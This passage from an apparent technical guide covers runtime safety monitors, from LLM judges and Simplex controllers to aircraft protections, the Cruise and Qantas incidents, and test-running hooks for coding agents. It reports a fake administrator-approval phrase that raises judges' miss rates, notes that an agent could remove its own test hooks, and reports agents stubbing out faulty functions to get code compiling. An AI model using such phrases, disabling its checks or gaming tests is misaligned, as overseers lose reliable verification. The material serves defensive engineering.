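An attacker can cause such a change deliberately. Ray added a short phrase claiming an administrator's prior approval to each of the 35 attackers' goals and kept the threshold at 0.5. The miss rate clearly rose for 8 of the 11 judges, by 20 to 60 percentage points. Gemma 2 9B's rose from 23% to 80%. The results for the other three judges, including two Claude models, were inconclusive. Even a much weaker attack can ruin the guarantee over a long run, because raising the miss rate by 1 percentage point raises the bound for a 50-step run by 50 points.

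The same phrase would have no effect on the payments gate, which never reads it. The company can give part of its privacy rule the same protection by adding an exact rule that allows attachments only to addresses on the approved list. This would block some harmless attachments, and the judge would still have to read the text of emails to addresses not on the list.

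## Backup controllers and command filters in aircraft, vehicles and robots

Blocking a payment leaves the money in the account, but a drone keeps flying after its command is blocked, so its fallback has to supply a safe command early enough to work.

### Switching while the fallback can still recover

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, pairs a high-performing but unverified main controller, such as a neural network, with a simpler fallback that engineers trust. It also has a monitor and a switch that connects one of the two controllers to the motors. On the drone, the main controller might plan a route for photographing crops, while the fallback only brakes and hovers.

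The monitor has to hand over control while the fallback can still keep the system safe. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) call the set of states from which the fallback can always do so its recoverable region, $R$. For a drone flying straight at the boundary, ignoring delays, $R$ contains the states in which the drone's distance $d$ from the boundary is at least its braking distance, $v^2/2a$.

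The monitor checks the drone at intervals, and the main controller's last command stays in force until the next check. It therefore has to predict the next state. If $x$ is the current state, $u$ the proposed command and $f(x,u)$ the state at the next check, the rule is

$$\text{allow } u \text{ if } f(x,u) \in R;\ \text{otherwise use the fallback now.}$$

Suppose the drone is flying at 15 metres per second and needs 22.5 metres to stop. The monitor checks it every 0.1 seconds, and the drone covers 1.5 metres between checks. At 24.5 metres from the line, the monitor lets the drone continue because it will still have 23 metres at the next check. At 23 metres the monitor makes it brake, because another step would leave only 21.5, and the drone stops half a metre before the line. If the monitor checked only whether the drone could stop from its current position, it would let the drone continue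 to 21.5 metres, and the drone would cross the line by a metre. A monitor that waited until the drone reached the line would stop it 22.5 metres past it.

If the drone starts in $R$, it stays there, because the monitor allows a command from the main controller only if it leads to another state in $R$, and the fallback keeps the drone in $R$ by definition. This holds however badly the main controller behaves, provided the engineers have proved the fallback safe and the predictions are accurate.

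For most machines, no short formula describes the recoverable region. Hobbs and colleagues instead describe monitors that, before accepting a command, simulate the fallback taking over at the next step and check that the whole path is safe and ends somewhere the machine can remain. A drone can hover and a car can park, but a fixed-wing aeroplane has to keep moving, so its path might end in a circle over open ground. Longer simulations allow the main controller more freedom, but errors in the model have more time to grow.

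The monitor and fallback also have to keep working when the main controller's software crashes or slows down. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) run a neural controller under Linux in one virtual machine. A second virtual machine runs the monitor and fallback and handles the sensors and motors. Both run on the same chip, isolated from each other by a hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines. If the neural network delivers its command late, the monitor can switch to the fallback. They tested this on a pendulum and a small rover.

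### A fallback that nobody has verified

A trusted fallback is hard to build when safety requires complicated manoeuvres, such as keeping a group of aircraft apart. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the fallback in advance. The fallback generates complete plans, and a trusted decision module checks each plan before storing it.

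At every step, the main controller proposes one command. The fallback planner then builds a sequence that begins with that command and ends in a state that is safe indefinitely. For the drone, this could be "fly forward for one step, brake for three seconds, hover". The decision module simulates the sequence. If the simulation confirms that the sequence is safe, the module stores it in place of the old plan and carries out its first command. If the sequence is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module continues with the plan it already has.

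The safety proof is by induction. The system starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so it always has one, even if both controllers produce nonsense. The proof assumes that the decision module is correct and that the model of the machine is accurate, including the disturbances it may meet. Mehmood and colleagues point out that rejecting every new plan would also be safe, so they also prove that the main controller stays in charge throughout if it always keeps a safe plan possible, the planner always finds one, and the decision module accepts every safe plan.

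In one simulation, neural networks flew 15 F-16s across a circle. When the networks controlled the aircraft directly, two collided. With the decision module, all 15 crossed while staying at least 1,500 feet apart, in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, as Phan and colleagues describe it, the fallback controller never returns control after taking over. This is safe, but the drone would hover until its battery ran low. But if the monitor returns control as soon as the drone is back in the recoverable region, the main controller may immediately repeat its mistake, causing control to switch rapidly back and forth.

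Phan and colleagues propose two rules that prevent this. The monitor can simulate the main controller for a short period and return control to it only if the simulation does not trigger another switch. More simply, the monitor can wait to return control until the system is a set distance from the switching boundary. In their tests, the exact period or distance made little difference.

Neither rule corrects the main controller. After the drone brakes and hovers, the main controller might take over again and fly it toward the same stretch of boundary. To prevent this kind of repetition, Phan and colleagues also retrain their neural controller while the fallback is in charge. A simpler remedy for the drone would be to give the route planner the location of that stretch of boundary.

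### Sharing information with the safety layer

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, try to reduce unnecessary interventions in automated cars. They extend Perception Simplex, a system that guards against a neural network missing an obstacle. A separate safety layer uses lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, and a geometric method that is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance $x$ if its height $y$ satisfies

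$$y \ge kx + b,$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the method. This sets a safe speed. With invented values of $k = 0.02$ and $b = 0.1$ metres, the method is certain to see an obstacle 0.7 metres tall from 30 metres away. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared can stop in that distance from about 17 metres per second, before any allowance for delay.

Perception Simplex has no lane information, so it may stop the car for a vehicle parked safely beside the car's lane. Synergistic Simplex lets the safety layer use the lane markings detected by the neural network, so the car releases the accelerator for an obstacle in the next lane instead of making an emergency stop. When the safety layer rejects an action, it can also send the obstacle's location to the main planner, which can then propose another route before the car brakes.

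The researchers simulated a neural network that failed to detect a stationary obstacle, running each condition ten times. This test used only the lane information.

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle close to the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Neural driver alone | Crashed in all runs | Finished all 10, no crashes |
| Perception Simplex | Stopped in all runs, no crashes | Finished 1, no crashes |
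| Synergistic Simplex | Stopped in all runs, no crashes | Finished 7, no crashes |

In a separate simulation, the planner could accept information from the safety layer, and the car finished 29 of 39 routes that had an obstacle in its lane. The planner has to react early, or the car reaches the emergency-braking zone first.

Bansal and colleagues allow the safety layer to use only information that does not feed into the function it guards. Lane detection qualifies under their definition because obstacle detection does not depend on it. They prove that the original guarantee survives when only obstacle detection fails. If both fail, the new link adds risk. Let $f_1$ be the chance that faulty lane detection leads directly to an unsafe action, $f_2$ the chance that an unguarded obstacle fault does, and $f_3$ the chance that the lane fault misleads the safety layer. The chance of an unsafe action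 is then $f_1$ with Perception Simplex and

$$f_1 + f_2f_3(1 - f_1)$$

with Synergistic Simplex. With illustrative values of 50%, 90% and 80%, it rises from 50% to 86%, compared with 95% for the neural driver alone.

The researchers treat this case as outside the guarantee, but it may not be rare. Both functions use the same camera and lidar data, so glare or dirt could plausibly affect both at once. The researchers also assume that obstacles do not move and sensors do not fail. The results justify further study of shared information, but they are weak evidence about city streets.

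### Filters that make the smallest change

Switching to full braking is abrupt. Hobbs and colleagues note that it can wear out the machinery and alarm passengers. A command filter starts earlier and makes smaller corrections.

The filter needs a barrier function $h(x)$, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The safe region is thus the set of states with $h(x) \ge 0$. Writing $\dot h$ for the rate at which $h$ changes, the filter allows only commands that satisfy

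$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h,$$

where the constant $\gamma$ is positive. Far from the edge, $h$ may fall quickly. As $h$ approaches zero it has to fall more slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. It follows that

$$h(t) \ge h(0)e^{-\gamma t},$$

so a system that starts inside never crosses the edge.

Consider a robot approaching a wall, with a controller that can set its speed directly. Let $h$ be the distance $d$ to the wall. If the robot approaches at speed $v$, then $\dot h = -v$, and the condition becomes

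$$v \le \gamma d.$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$ per second, the robot may approach the wall at up to 5 metres per second when it is 10 metres away, but at only 1 metre per second when it is 2 metres away. If its main controller keeps commanding full speed, the filter lets the robot cover nine-tenths of the distance in about 4.6 seconds, and the robot keeps getting closer without touching the wall.

Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter chooses the one nearest to the original:

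$$u_{\text{actual}} = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{desired}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h \ge -\gamma h.$$

If the robot is 4 metres from the wall and its controller requests 6 metres per second towards the wall and 8 along it, the filter reduces the 6 to 2 and leaves the 8 unchanged. A fallback that only brakes would stop the robot in both directions.

A real drone can't change its speed instantly. To follow $v = \gamma d$, it has to decelerate at $\gamma v$. If it can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared, $\gamma$ can't exceed one third at 15 metres per second, and the filter starts to slow it 45 metres from the boundary, twice its stopping distance. A better barrier function includes the stopping distance:

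$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

If $u$ is the drone's acceleration towards the boundary, the condition now gives

$$u \le a\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right).$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, a drone flying at 15 metres per second must stop accelerating when it is 52.5 metres from the line. At the same speed, it would have to brake at 3.75 metres per second squared when 30 metres away, and at the full 5 metres per second squared when 22.5 metres away. Raising $\gamma$ to 2 delays the first intervention until the drone is 30 metres away, but makes the braking build up more suddenly.

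It is hard to find a function $h$ for which a permitted command always exists. If an engineer used only the distance to the wall, the resulting formula would not include acceleration, the one quantity the drone can control directly. Hobbs and colleagues also recommend a fallback for when the filter finds no acceptable command, for example after a gust has pushed the drone outside the safe region. The Robotarium, a laboratory where researchers remotely run their own code on a swarm of real robots, uses such a filter to prevent collisions without anyone having to verify each visitor's program.

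### Shields for learned policies

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trial and error with rewards. A shield restricts such a policy to actions after which the system can remain safe. If there are finitely many possible states and actions, a program can compute the restrictions in advance.

Suppose a drone has to return to its pad before its battery runs out. Its state is its distance from the pad, $k$ squares, and its remaining charge, $b$ units. It can fly one square out, fly one square back or take a photograph, and each action uses one unit of charge. The program first marks every state in which the drone is away from the pad with no charge. It then marks any state from which every action leads to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. A drone two squares out with one unit left is marked in the second round, since no action can bring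 it home. The unmarked states are those with $b \ge k$.

The shield then removes every action that leads to a marked state. When the drone is three squares out with four units left, the shield removes "fly out", which would leave the drone four squares away with three units. The drone may still take a photograph, but after that the only action left is to fly back. If wind could double the number of units any move uses, the shield would have to allow for the higher number on every move.

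The number of states limits this method. A thousand positions and a hundred battery levels give 100,000 states, which a computer can handle easily. A second drone with its own position and battery raises the number to 10 billion. The shield also accounts only for the outcomes its designers listed, so it offers no protection against a gust stronger than any on that list.

A policy that is shielded during training can fail to learn to avoid unsafe actions itself. Phan and colleagues trained neural controllers to balance a pendulum in two ways. In one, a safe action replaced each unrecoverable one, and the controller learned only from the replacement. In the other, the controller was penalized for the unrecoverable action and the attempt ended safely. They then tested the controllers from 1,000 starting positions without replacing any actions. The controllers trained on replacements chose an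 unrecoverable action every time, and those trained with penalties never did. The experiment covered only one small system, but it is a good reason to keep the shield on after training and to penalize the policy for unsafe actions during training.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining a monitor, a safe controller and a shield in robots and vehicles that use large general-purpose models. The model would help interpret the scene and suggest plans but would not control the machine directly. The paper sets out a research agenda, so it does not show how well this would work.

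### Protection against the pilot's own commands

Airliners have used related methods for decades, with a human pilot as the main controller. In normal flight, an Airbus pilot who pulls the sidestick fully back can't load the wings beyond 2.5 times the aircraft's weight. The flight computers also limit the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, because the wing stalls when that angle becomes too large. Near the stall, the computers keep the nose from rising further, whatever the pilot commands. Boeing chose softer limits for its 777, which pilots can exceed by pulling harder. Soft limits let a pilot who notices a computer error override it, but they give less protection against the pilot's own errors.

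Some fighter aircraft use the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). According to Hobbs and colleagues, it simulates a recovery manoeuvre during flight and compares the predicted path with a digital terrain map. It takes control if that path would come within a safety buffer above the ground. On the F-16, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, then returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the terrain.

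In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona during a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. During the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. An earlier AFRL article gave 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. AFRL, which developed the system, also estimates that it can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths caused by flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. The individual saves are strong evidence that the system works, since an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would be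 unlikely to survive without it. The F-35 received the system in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy is to install it on two more types.

Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third, because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots do so. In 1995, the designers therefore had pilots fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They concluded that pilots would not consider an intervention a nuisance if it came within 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment.

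The first requirement also covers failures. Auto GCAS doesn't act if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because false information about which way is up could make it pull the aircraft into the ground. Like a gate that fails open, it leaves the pilot in control. This would not suit a drone without a pilot, which needs a second fallback that works without the failed part.

NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that in December 2025 a Taiwanese F-16 pilot passed out and his aircraft fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before another pilot's radio calls woke him. The aircraft did not yet have Auto GCAS because engineers first had to adapt it to the older model's analogue flight controls. Another F-16 crashed into the sea the following month. A former instructor warned against blaming the crash on the lack of Auto GCAS, because the system takes its data from the mission computer and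 could not have acted if that computer had failed.

### Learned controllers on the X-62A, and a standard

The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force has modified so that experimental software can fly it. The aircraft's own systems monitor for dangerous conditions, and either those systems or the safety pilots on board can disconnect the software. In December 2022, DARPA, the US military's research agency, began flying the aircraft with controllers trained by machine learning. By September 2023 it had made 21 test flights, including dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA reported that the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights, and that engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the tests.

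Those changes would have been very slow if every new version had needed the same verification as a certified flight controller. The flights therefore support the practical case for a trusted boundary around untrusted software. They are weak evidence that the controllers were safe by themselves, because there were only 21 flights and pilots were ready to intervene.

In 2017 the standards body ASTM International published F3269, a standard for keeping unmanned aircraft within safe bounds when they use complex functions. It describes a Simplex-style design with monitors and recovery functions. Hobbs and colleagues report that a second version, from 2021, allows for other kinds of filter. The standard gives developers and regulators a common design to discuss, but each developer still has to show that its own monitor and fallback work.

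F3269 allows several fallbacks, which can conflict. If a drone is about to hit a hill and cross the farm's boundary at the same time, a system that deals with the most urgent danger first may send the drone over the hill and across the boundary. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a single integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but would cost more and take longer to develop. With separate fallbacks, the operator has to decide beforehand which limit the drone may break.

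### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when it suddenly pitched down, then did so again less than three minutes later. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that at least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.

One of the aircraft's three air data units, which supply the flight computers with measurements, had begun to produce brief false values, including an angle of attack of more than 50 degrees. The true angle was about 2 degrees, and the aircraft was not close to a stall. The flight computers treated the false value as an approaching stall and lowered the nose.

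The designers had anticipated bad sensor data. The computers compared the three units and normally used the average of the first two. If one of these two values strayed too far, the computers kept the last good average for 1.2 seconds and then returned to the current values. If the disagreement lasted longer than a second, they rejected the unit altogether. On Flight 72, one false spike ended too soon for the computers to reject the unit. A second was present when the 1.2 seconds ran out, and the computers used it as valid data.

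Using the middle of the three values at every moment would have excluded any single false reading. Tests of such a monitor have to include faults that come and go, because a check that handles a single fault, long or short, may still fail when two short faults occur a certain time apart.

The accident doesn't show that the protection was a bad idea, because the investigators knew of no other case in which this weakness had affected the flight path in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. But the protection did add a danger, since a pilot who saw an absurd reading in level flight would have been unlikely to push the nose down. A monitor should require better evidence before it triggers a stronger fallback action. The 737 MAX had much weaker safeguards against false readings. Its MCAS software acted on a single angle-of-attack sensor, and a false reading triggered it in both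 crashes.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her and stopped on top of her. It then tried to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that the car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7 miles per hour, and that this manoeuvre increased the risk of further injury.

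The car pulled over as a fallback, which makes sense after a minor bump because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. In its recall report to the US road-safety regulator, Cruise explained that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over. The car should have stayed still, because a woman was lying under it. An engineering firm hired by Cruise found that her legs were in view of a side camera throughout, but that the software neither identified nor tracked them.

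In Simplex terms, the fallback was safe only from some states, and the monitor misidentified the car's state. To prevent the second injury, the software needed to detect that a collision had made its model of the surroundings unreliable. Better braking would not have been enough, nor would a proof that the car could pull over without hitting other traffic. An attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would have got out to look.

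Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would remain stationary in a case like this. It estimated that the original fault could have led to a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary test driving would rarely encounter such a case, so engineers have to look for it deliberately by asking what could make each fallback the wrong action. Pulling over, for example, is wrong if a person is under the car. If the monitor can't rule that out, staying put and calling for help is the better default, even though the car may block the lane for an hour.

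## Test suites that run automatically while the agent works

Once engineers have found a rare case, such as the pedestrian under the Cruise car, they can store it as a test, and any later version of the software that gets the case wrong will fail that test. A coding agent can make hundreds of edits in a day, and nobody will run the tests by hand after each one, so developers set up the agent's loop to run the test suite automatically.

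A test suite also catches mistakes that a gate can't. An edit that breaks a program usually violates no declared limit, and the damage appears only when someone runs the program.

### One change, from edit to merge

Suppose the company's payments gate still counts each of a supplier's accounts separately, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is assigned to make the gate add them together. Claude Code triggers an event at each step of this work, and developers can attach a hook to each event.

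| Step | Event | Check | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an edit | `PreToolUse` | Is the file one that the agent may change? | The edit doesn't happen |
| After an edit | `PostToolUse` | Fast tests of the cap | The edit stays, and the model receives the message |
| The agent marks a task as completed | `TaskCompleted` | Tests for that task | The task stays open |
| The agent finishes its response | `Stop` | Full suite | The agent has to continue |
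| Merge | None (a separate server) | Full suite on a clean copy | The change stays out of the main code |

The agent edits the function that adds up the day's payments. A hook then runs the few dozen tests for the cap, which pass within seconds. When the agent reports that the job is done, the `Stop` event fires and a second hook runs the full suite.

One test fails. In it, Hartmann has €320 in pending payments, the assistant proposes another €200, and the gate should block the new payment. The new function counts only payments the bank has already sent, so it lets the €200 through. The hook's script prints this result and exits with code 2, and Claude Code passes the printed text to the model as the reason to keep working. The agent changes the function to include pending payments, and the fast tests run again after the edit. When the agent finishes a second time, the full suite passes and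 the turn ends.

The separate server still has to run the suite before the merge, because the `Stop` hook doesn't guarantee that the tests pass. According to Anthropic, the `Stop` event doesn't fire if a user interrupts the agent. If a connection error ends the turn, a different event fires, and its hooks can't block anything. Claude Code also overrides the `Stop` hook after the hook has sent the agent back eight times in a row. The count restarts whenever the agent calls a tool, so this cap only ends the turn of an agent that keeps replying without acting. Stopping an agent that keeps trying bad repairs requires a limit on rounds or spending.

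If a hook runs the fast tests only after the agent uses an editing tool, it won't run when the agent changes the same file with a shell command. Developers can prevent this by running the fast tests after every tool call. They can also run slow tests in the background while the agent continues, but a background hook can't block anything, and the model usually gets the results only on the next turn of the conversation.

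### When the hook itself fails

Most Unix programs report failure with exit code 1, but Claude Code treats only code 2 as a decision to block. The table shows what happens when a hook's script returns only an exit code.

| The hook's script | Before a tool call | Before a tool call, if set to block on failure | When the agent finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exits with 0 | Call proceeds | Call proceeds | Agent may stop |
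| Exits with 2 | Call blocked | Call blocked | Agent has to continue |
| Exits with 1 or any other code | Call proceeds | Call blocked | Agent may stop |
| Can't start, for example because the file is missing | Call proceeds | Call blocked | Agent may stop |
| Runs out of time | Call proceeds | Call blocked | Agent may stop |

A call that proceeds still has to pass Claude Code's ordinary permission checks.

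Two common mistakes can therefore disable a suite without anyone noticing for a while. If the `Stop` hook calls a test program that reports failures with code 1, the agent can stop however many tests fail, so the script has to change the 1 to a 2. A suite can also exceed the hook's time limit, which is ten minutes by default for most events. Claude Code would cancel a twelve-minute suite, discard its output and let the agent stop. Even when a `Stop` script exits with 2, Claude Code treats the hook as broken and ignores the block if the script's only output is an error message saying that a file is missing. A real test failure with the same wording could be ignored too.

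Failing open makes sense for hooks that are conveniences. If a developer mistypes the path to a code formatter, the agent should still be able to edit. A hook that enforces a policy should fail closed, which developers can arrange by setting `onFailure` to `"block"`. That setting has no effect on hooks that run when the agent finishes, because blocking there sends the agent back to work and, according to Anthropic, the agent can't repair a hook that won't run. This exception prevents an expensive loop, but it means that only the server's check before the merge can fail closed on the finished work.

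The coding tool Cursor uses the same convention. According to its documentation, exit code 2 blocks an action, and other failures let it proceed unless the developer chooses otherwise. OpenHands, an open-source toolkit for coding agents, copied Claude Code's rules and warns its users about exit code 1.

Reports on Cursor's support forum show that both choices have drawbacks. In *beforeShellExecution hook*, a user's script tried to block a command, but its output was badly formatted and the command ran. Cursor conceded in its reply that failing open was the wrong default for security. In *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, a script blocked forbidden commands when the user tested it by hand but allowed them in real runs. On Windows, Cursor had been adding an invisible character to the start of the script's input, so the script couldn't read it and its error handler allowed the command.

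Users who chose to fail closed had the opposite problem. *Agent Shell hard-locks* describes bursts of errors in which Cursor couldn't start any hook, so the agent couldn't run any shell command, often for several minutes. In *Hooks no longer accept null and failed closed*, another user complained that after an update, Cursor treated an empty answer from a hook as invalid and blocked the action. Earlier versions had allowed the action.

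These individual bug reports can't establish how often hooks fail, but they show that testing a hook's script by hand is not enough. A developer should also trigger the hook through the agent, once with a forbidden action and once with the script removed.

### Who can switch the tests off

Claude Code reads its hooks from settings files. A project's file is part of its repository, so anyone who can change the repository can change the hooks, and one setting turns all of them off. Administrators can define managed hooks, which users and projects can't disable.

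The agent may be able to edit the settings too. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code power user customization* (December 2025), direct edits to hooks had to go through a review menu before they took effect. In Anthropic's current reference, that menu is read-only and Claude Code normally picks up edits automatically. An agent might therefore remove the hook that runs its tests, unless a permission rule prevents it. Another hook can block changed settings before they take effect. OpenAI's Codex is stricter by default, requiring someone to review and trust a command hook before it runs, unless an administrator manages the hook.

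For the payments gate, the company could make the full suite a managed hook and leave the fast tests to the developers. The hook would still run whatever test files are in the repository, so the company also needs to prevent the agent from weakening them.

On a job that lasts many sessions, the company can keep a list of required features, each marked as failing until its tests pass. The agent needs to read this list, but only the test program should be able to change a feature's status. A hook that guards the editing tools would not be enough, because the agent could rewrite the file with a shell command. Anthropic describes the filters that decide when a hook runs as best-effort, so it advises developers to use Claude Code's permission system for firm prohibitions. File permissions in the operating system would be safer still.

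### Tests for a declared limit

The mistakes most likely to matter in the payments gate happen close to the cap. If Hartmann has already received €320, three payments test the edge:

| New payment | Total for the day | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| €179.99 | €499.99 | Allowed |
| €180.00 | €500.00 | Allowed |
| €180.01 | €500.01 | Blocked |

The middle case catches the mistake of writing "at least 500" instead of "more than 500", which the other two cases would miss. Similar tests check the drone's 38-metre braking distance. The drone may continue at 38.1 metres but must brake at 38.0 and 37.9. Without the test at exactly 38 metres, two programmers could reasonably disagree about whether the drone must brake at that distance.

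A cumulative cap also needs tests with several payments in a row, and there are too many possible sequences for anyone to write them all out. In property-based testing, the developer instead writes down a rule that must always hold, and a program generates sequences that try to break it:

```
def check_daily_cap(events):
    bank = FakeBank()
    gate = Gate(bank)
    for event in events:
        event.run(gate)
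        assert bank.most_paid_to_one_supplier_today() <= 500
```

The events could include payments to either of a supplier's accounts, requests that time out, retries, refunds and the date change at midnight. When a sequence breaks the rule, the testing program removes events and simplifies amounts until it has a short example that still fails.

The gate function shown earlier, which blocks a payment if `spent + call.amount > cap`, would pass all three tests in the table. A generated sequence could still defeat it with a payment of −€0.01 followed by one of €500.01. If the ledger records the negative payment before the bank rejects it, the gate calculates a total of exactly €500 and allows the second payment. In the same way, a first payment of −€200 would allow a second of €700.

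The generator should often choose the exact amount left under the cap, or a cent more or less. If it picks amounts evenly between €0.01 and €1,000, only one payment in 100,000 will be exactly €500.

Mutation testing checks the test suite for gaps. A program makes one change to the gate, runs the suite and records whether any test fails. It then restores the gate and tries another change.

| Deliberate change to the gate | Test that should fail |
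|---|---|
| "More than 500" becomes "at least 500" | The payment that brings the total to exactly €500 |
| The cap becomes 501 | The payment that brings the total to €500.01 |
| The gate ignores pending payments | A request that times out, followed by a retry |
| The gate counts each account separately | Payments to both of a supplier's accounts |
| The gate reserves the money after paying instead of before | Two payments of €300 at the same moment |

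If no test fails after a change, the suite would also miss the same mistake made by accident. However, some changes make no practical difference, and a person has to sort those out. For example, when all amounts are in whole cents, blocking totals of "at least €500.01" has the same effect as blocking totals of "more than €500". The method is also slow. Running a 30-second suite for each of 200 changes takes an hour and 40 minutes, which suits a nightly run better than a run after each edit.

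A wrong number in the company's record of limits is harder to catch. The gate and the tests both read the cap from that record, so every test will still pass if the cap is mistyped. The suite therefore also has to check the recorded value against the reason for it. For the drone, a test can recalculate the stopping distance from the recorded speed, delay, braking and position error, and fail if the result is more than the recorded 38 metres. If somebody raises the top speed to 20 metres per second, the result becomes 61 metres and the test fails. For the payments, the finance team could declare that it accepts a loss of at most €2,500 through one supplier between reconciliations. A test would then multiply the cap by the five days between reconciliations and reject any cap above €500.

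### Two large jobs

In 2026 Anthropic employees described two programming jobs in which many copies of Claude worked in parallel for days, with test suites doing most of the checking. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, had agents start from scratch and write a compiler, a program that turns C source code into machine code. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, had them translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from Zig into Rust.

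| | C compiler | Bun |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Two weeks | 11 days |
| Agents at once | 16 | About 64 |
| Code | 100,000 lines written | 535,496 lines of Zig translated |
| Cost | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 |
| Tests | Public compiler test suites and builds of real programs | About 60,000 tests with 1.4 million assertions on Linux |
| Result at the end | 99% passed in most suites | All passed on six platforms |
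| Defects reported | Fails on some projects; slow output; needs another compiler for one part of Linux | 19 known regressions, since fixed |

Each of Carlini's agents started in a fresh container with no memory of earlier sessions, so it relied on the tests and written progress notes to find out what was left to do. He kept the test output to a few lines and put the details in a log file, because long output fills up the model's prompt. He found that the agents would spend hours running tests if he let them, so he added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the suite.

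Each agent kept the same sample from run to run, which let it see whether its own change had broken anything in that sample. Different agents had different samples. With 10% samples, a single agent has only a one in ten chance of covering a particular test. If all 16 use independent samples, the chance that at least one covers it is

$$1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 81\%.$$

With 1% samples, it is only 15%. Sampling is therefore useful for quick feedback, but somebody still has to run the full suite before accepting the work.

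The agents got stuck when they reached the Linux operating system. Compiling it was effectively a single enormous test, and all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the system's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting system worked, the fault was not in the selected files; otherwise, the test could narrow the selection down. This let each agent look for different bugs in different files.

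Late in the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added a server that reran the tests and enforced them more strictly, but he reports that new features and repairs still frequently broke things that had worked. The finished compiler can build Linux for three kinds of processor. It calls GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors because its output for that stage was too large. The programs it compiles run more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimisations switched off. According to Willison (2026), the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

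Bun was better suited to this approach because it already had a large test suite. The tests were written in TypeScript, not Zig, so they could check the Rust version without changes. They were of little use at first because the translated code did not compile. The agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, and some agents replaced faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner had to tell the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds.

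When the full suite first ran on the test servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later the number was 23. Sumner merged the new version only after every test had passed, and he personally checked that the tests were running and that nobody had skipped or deleted any. Two other copies of Claude also reviewed each change, and Sumner read much of the code and corrected the agents' instructions when he saw a recurring mistake.

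One of the 19 regressions was a wrong limit. Bun stores long filenames in blocks, and the Zig version had space for 2,048 in each. An agent left a placeholder of 64 in the Rust version, which reduced the total from 8.4 million filenames to 270,272. Bun crashed when users' projects reached the lower limit. The suite had passed with the wrong number, so apparently none of its 1.4 million assertions tested that limit. Changing the constant deliberately, as in mutation testing, would have revealed the missing test.

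Another regression appeared only in the release build, the version that users receive. The Rust compiler removes certain checks from release builds, and the agents had translated a line in which such a check also contained code the program needed. The debug build, which developers use for testing, behaved correctly. A suite should therefore run on the build that users will get.

One test also failed because of a harmless change to a limit. It gave Bun a file with 25,000 nested levels and expected an error, but the Rust version used less memory for each level and read the file successfully. When a test of a limit fails, a person may have to decide whether the change in behaviour is welcome.

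After the merge, Sumner's team added a program that generates unusual inputs for Bun's parsers, which read code and data files. It ran the parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 fixes. Anthropic now uses the Rust version in Claude Code, which Willison (2026) confirmed by examining the program on his own computer. Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed the switch. This is decent evidence that the translation works in ordinary use, though mainly for the parts of Bun that Claude Code relies on.

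### How much the tests contributed

The two projects show that agents can complete very large jobs with a standing test suite as their main source of feedback. They are much weaker evidence of how much the feedback improved the result, because neither project had a comparison group without it. Both projects also come from the company that sells the model.

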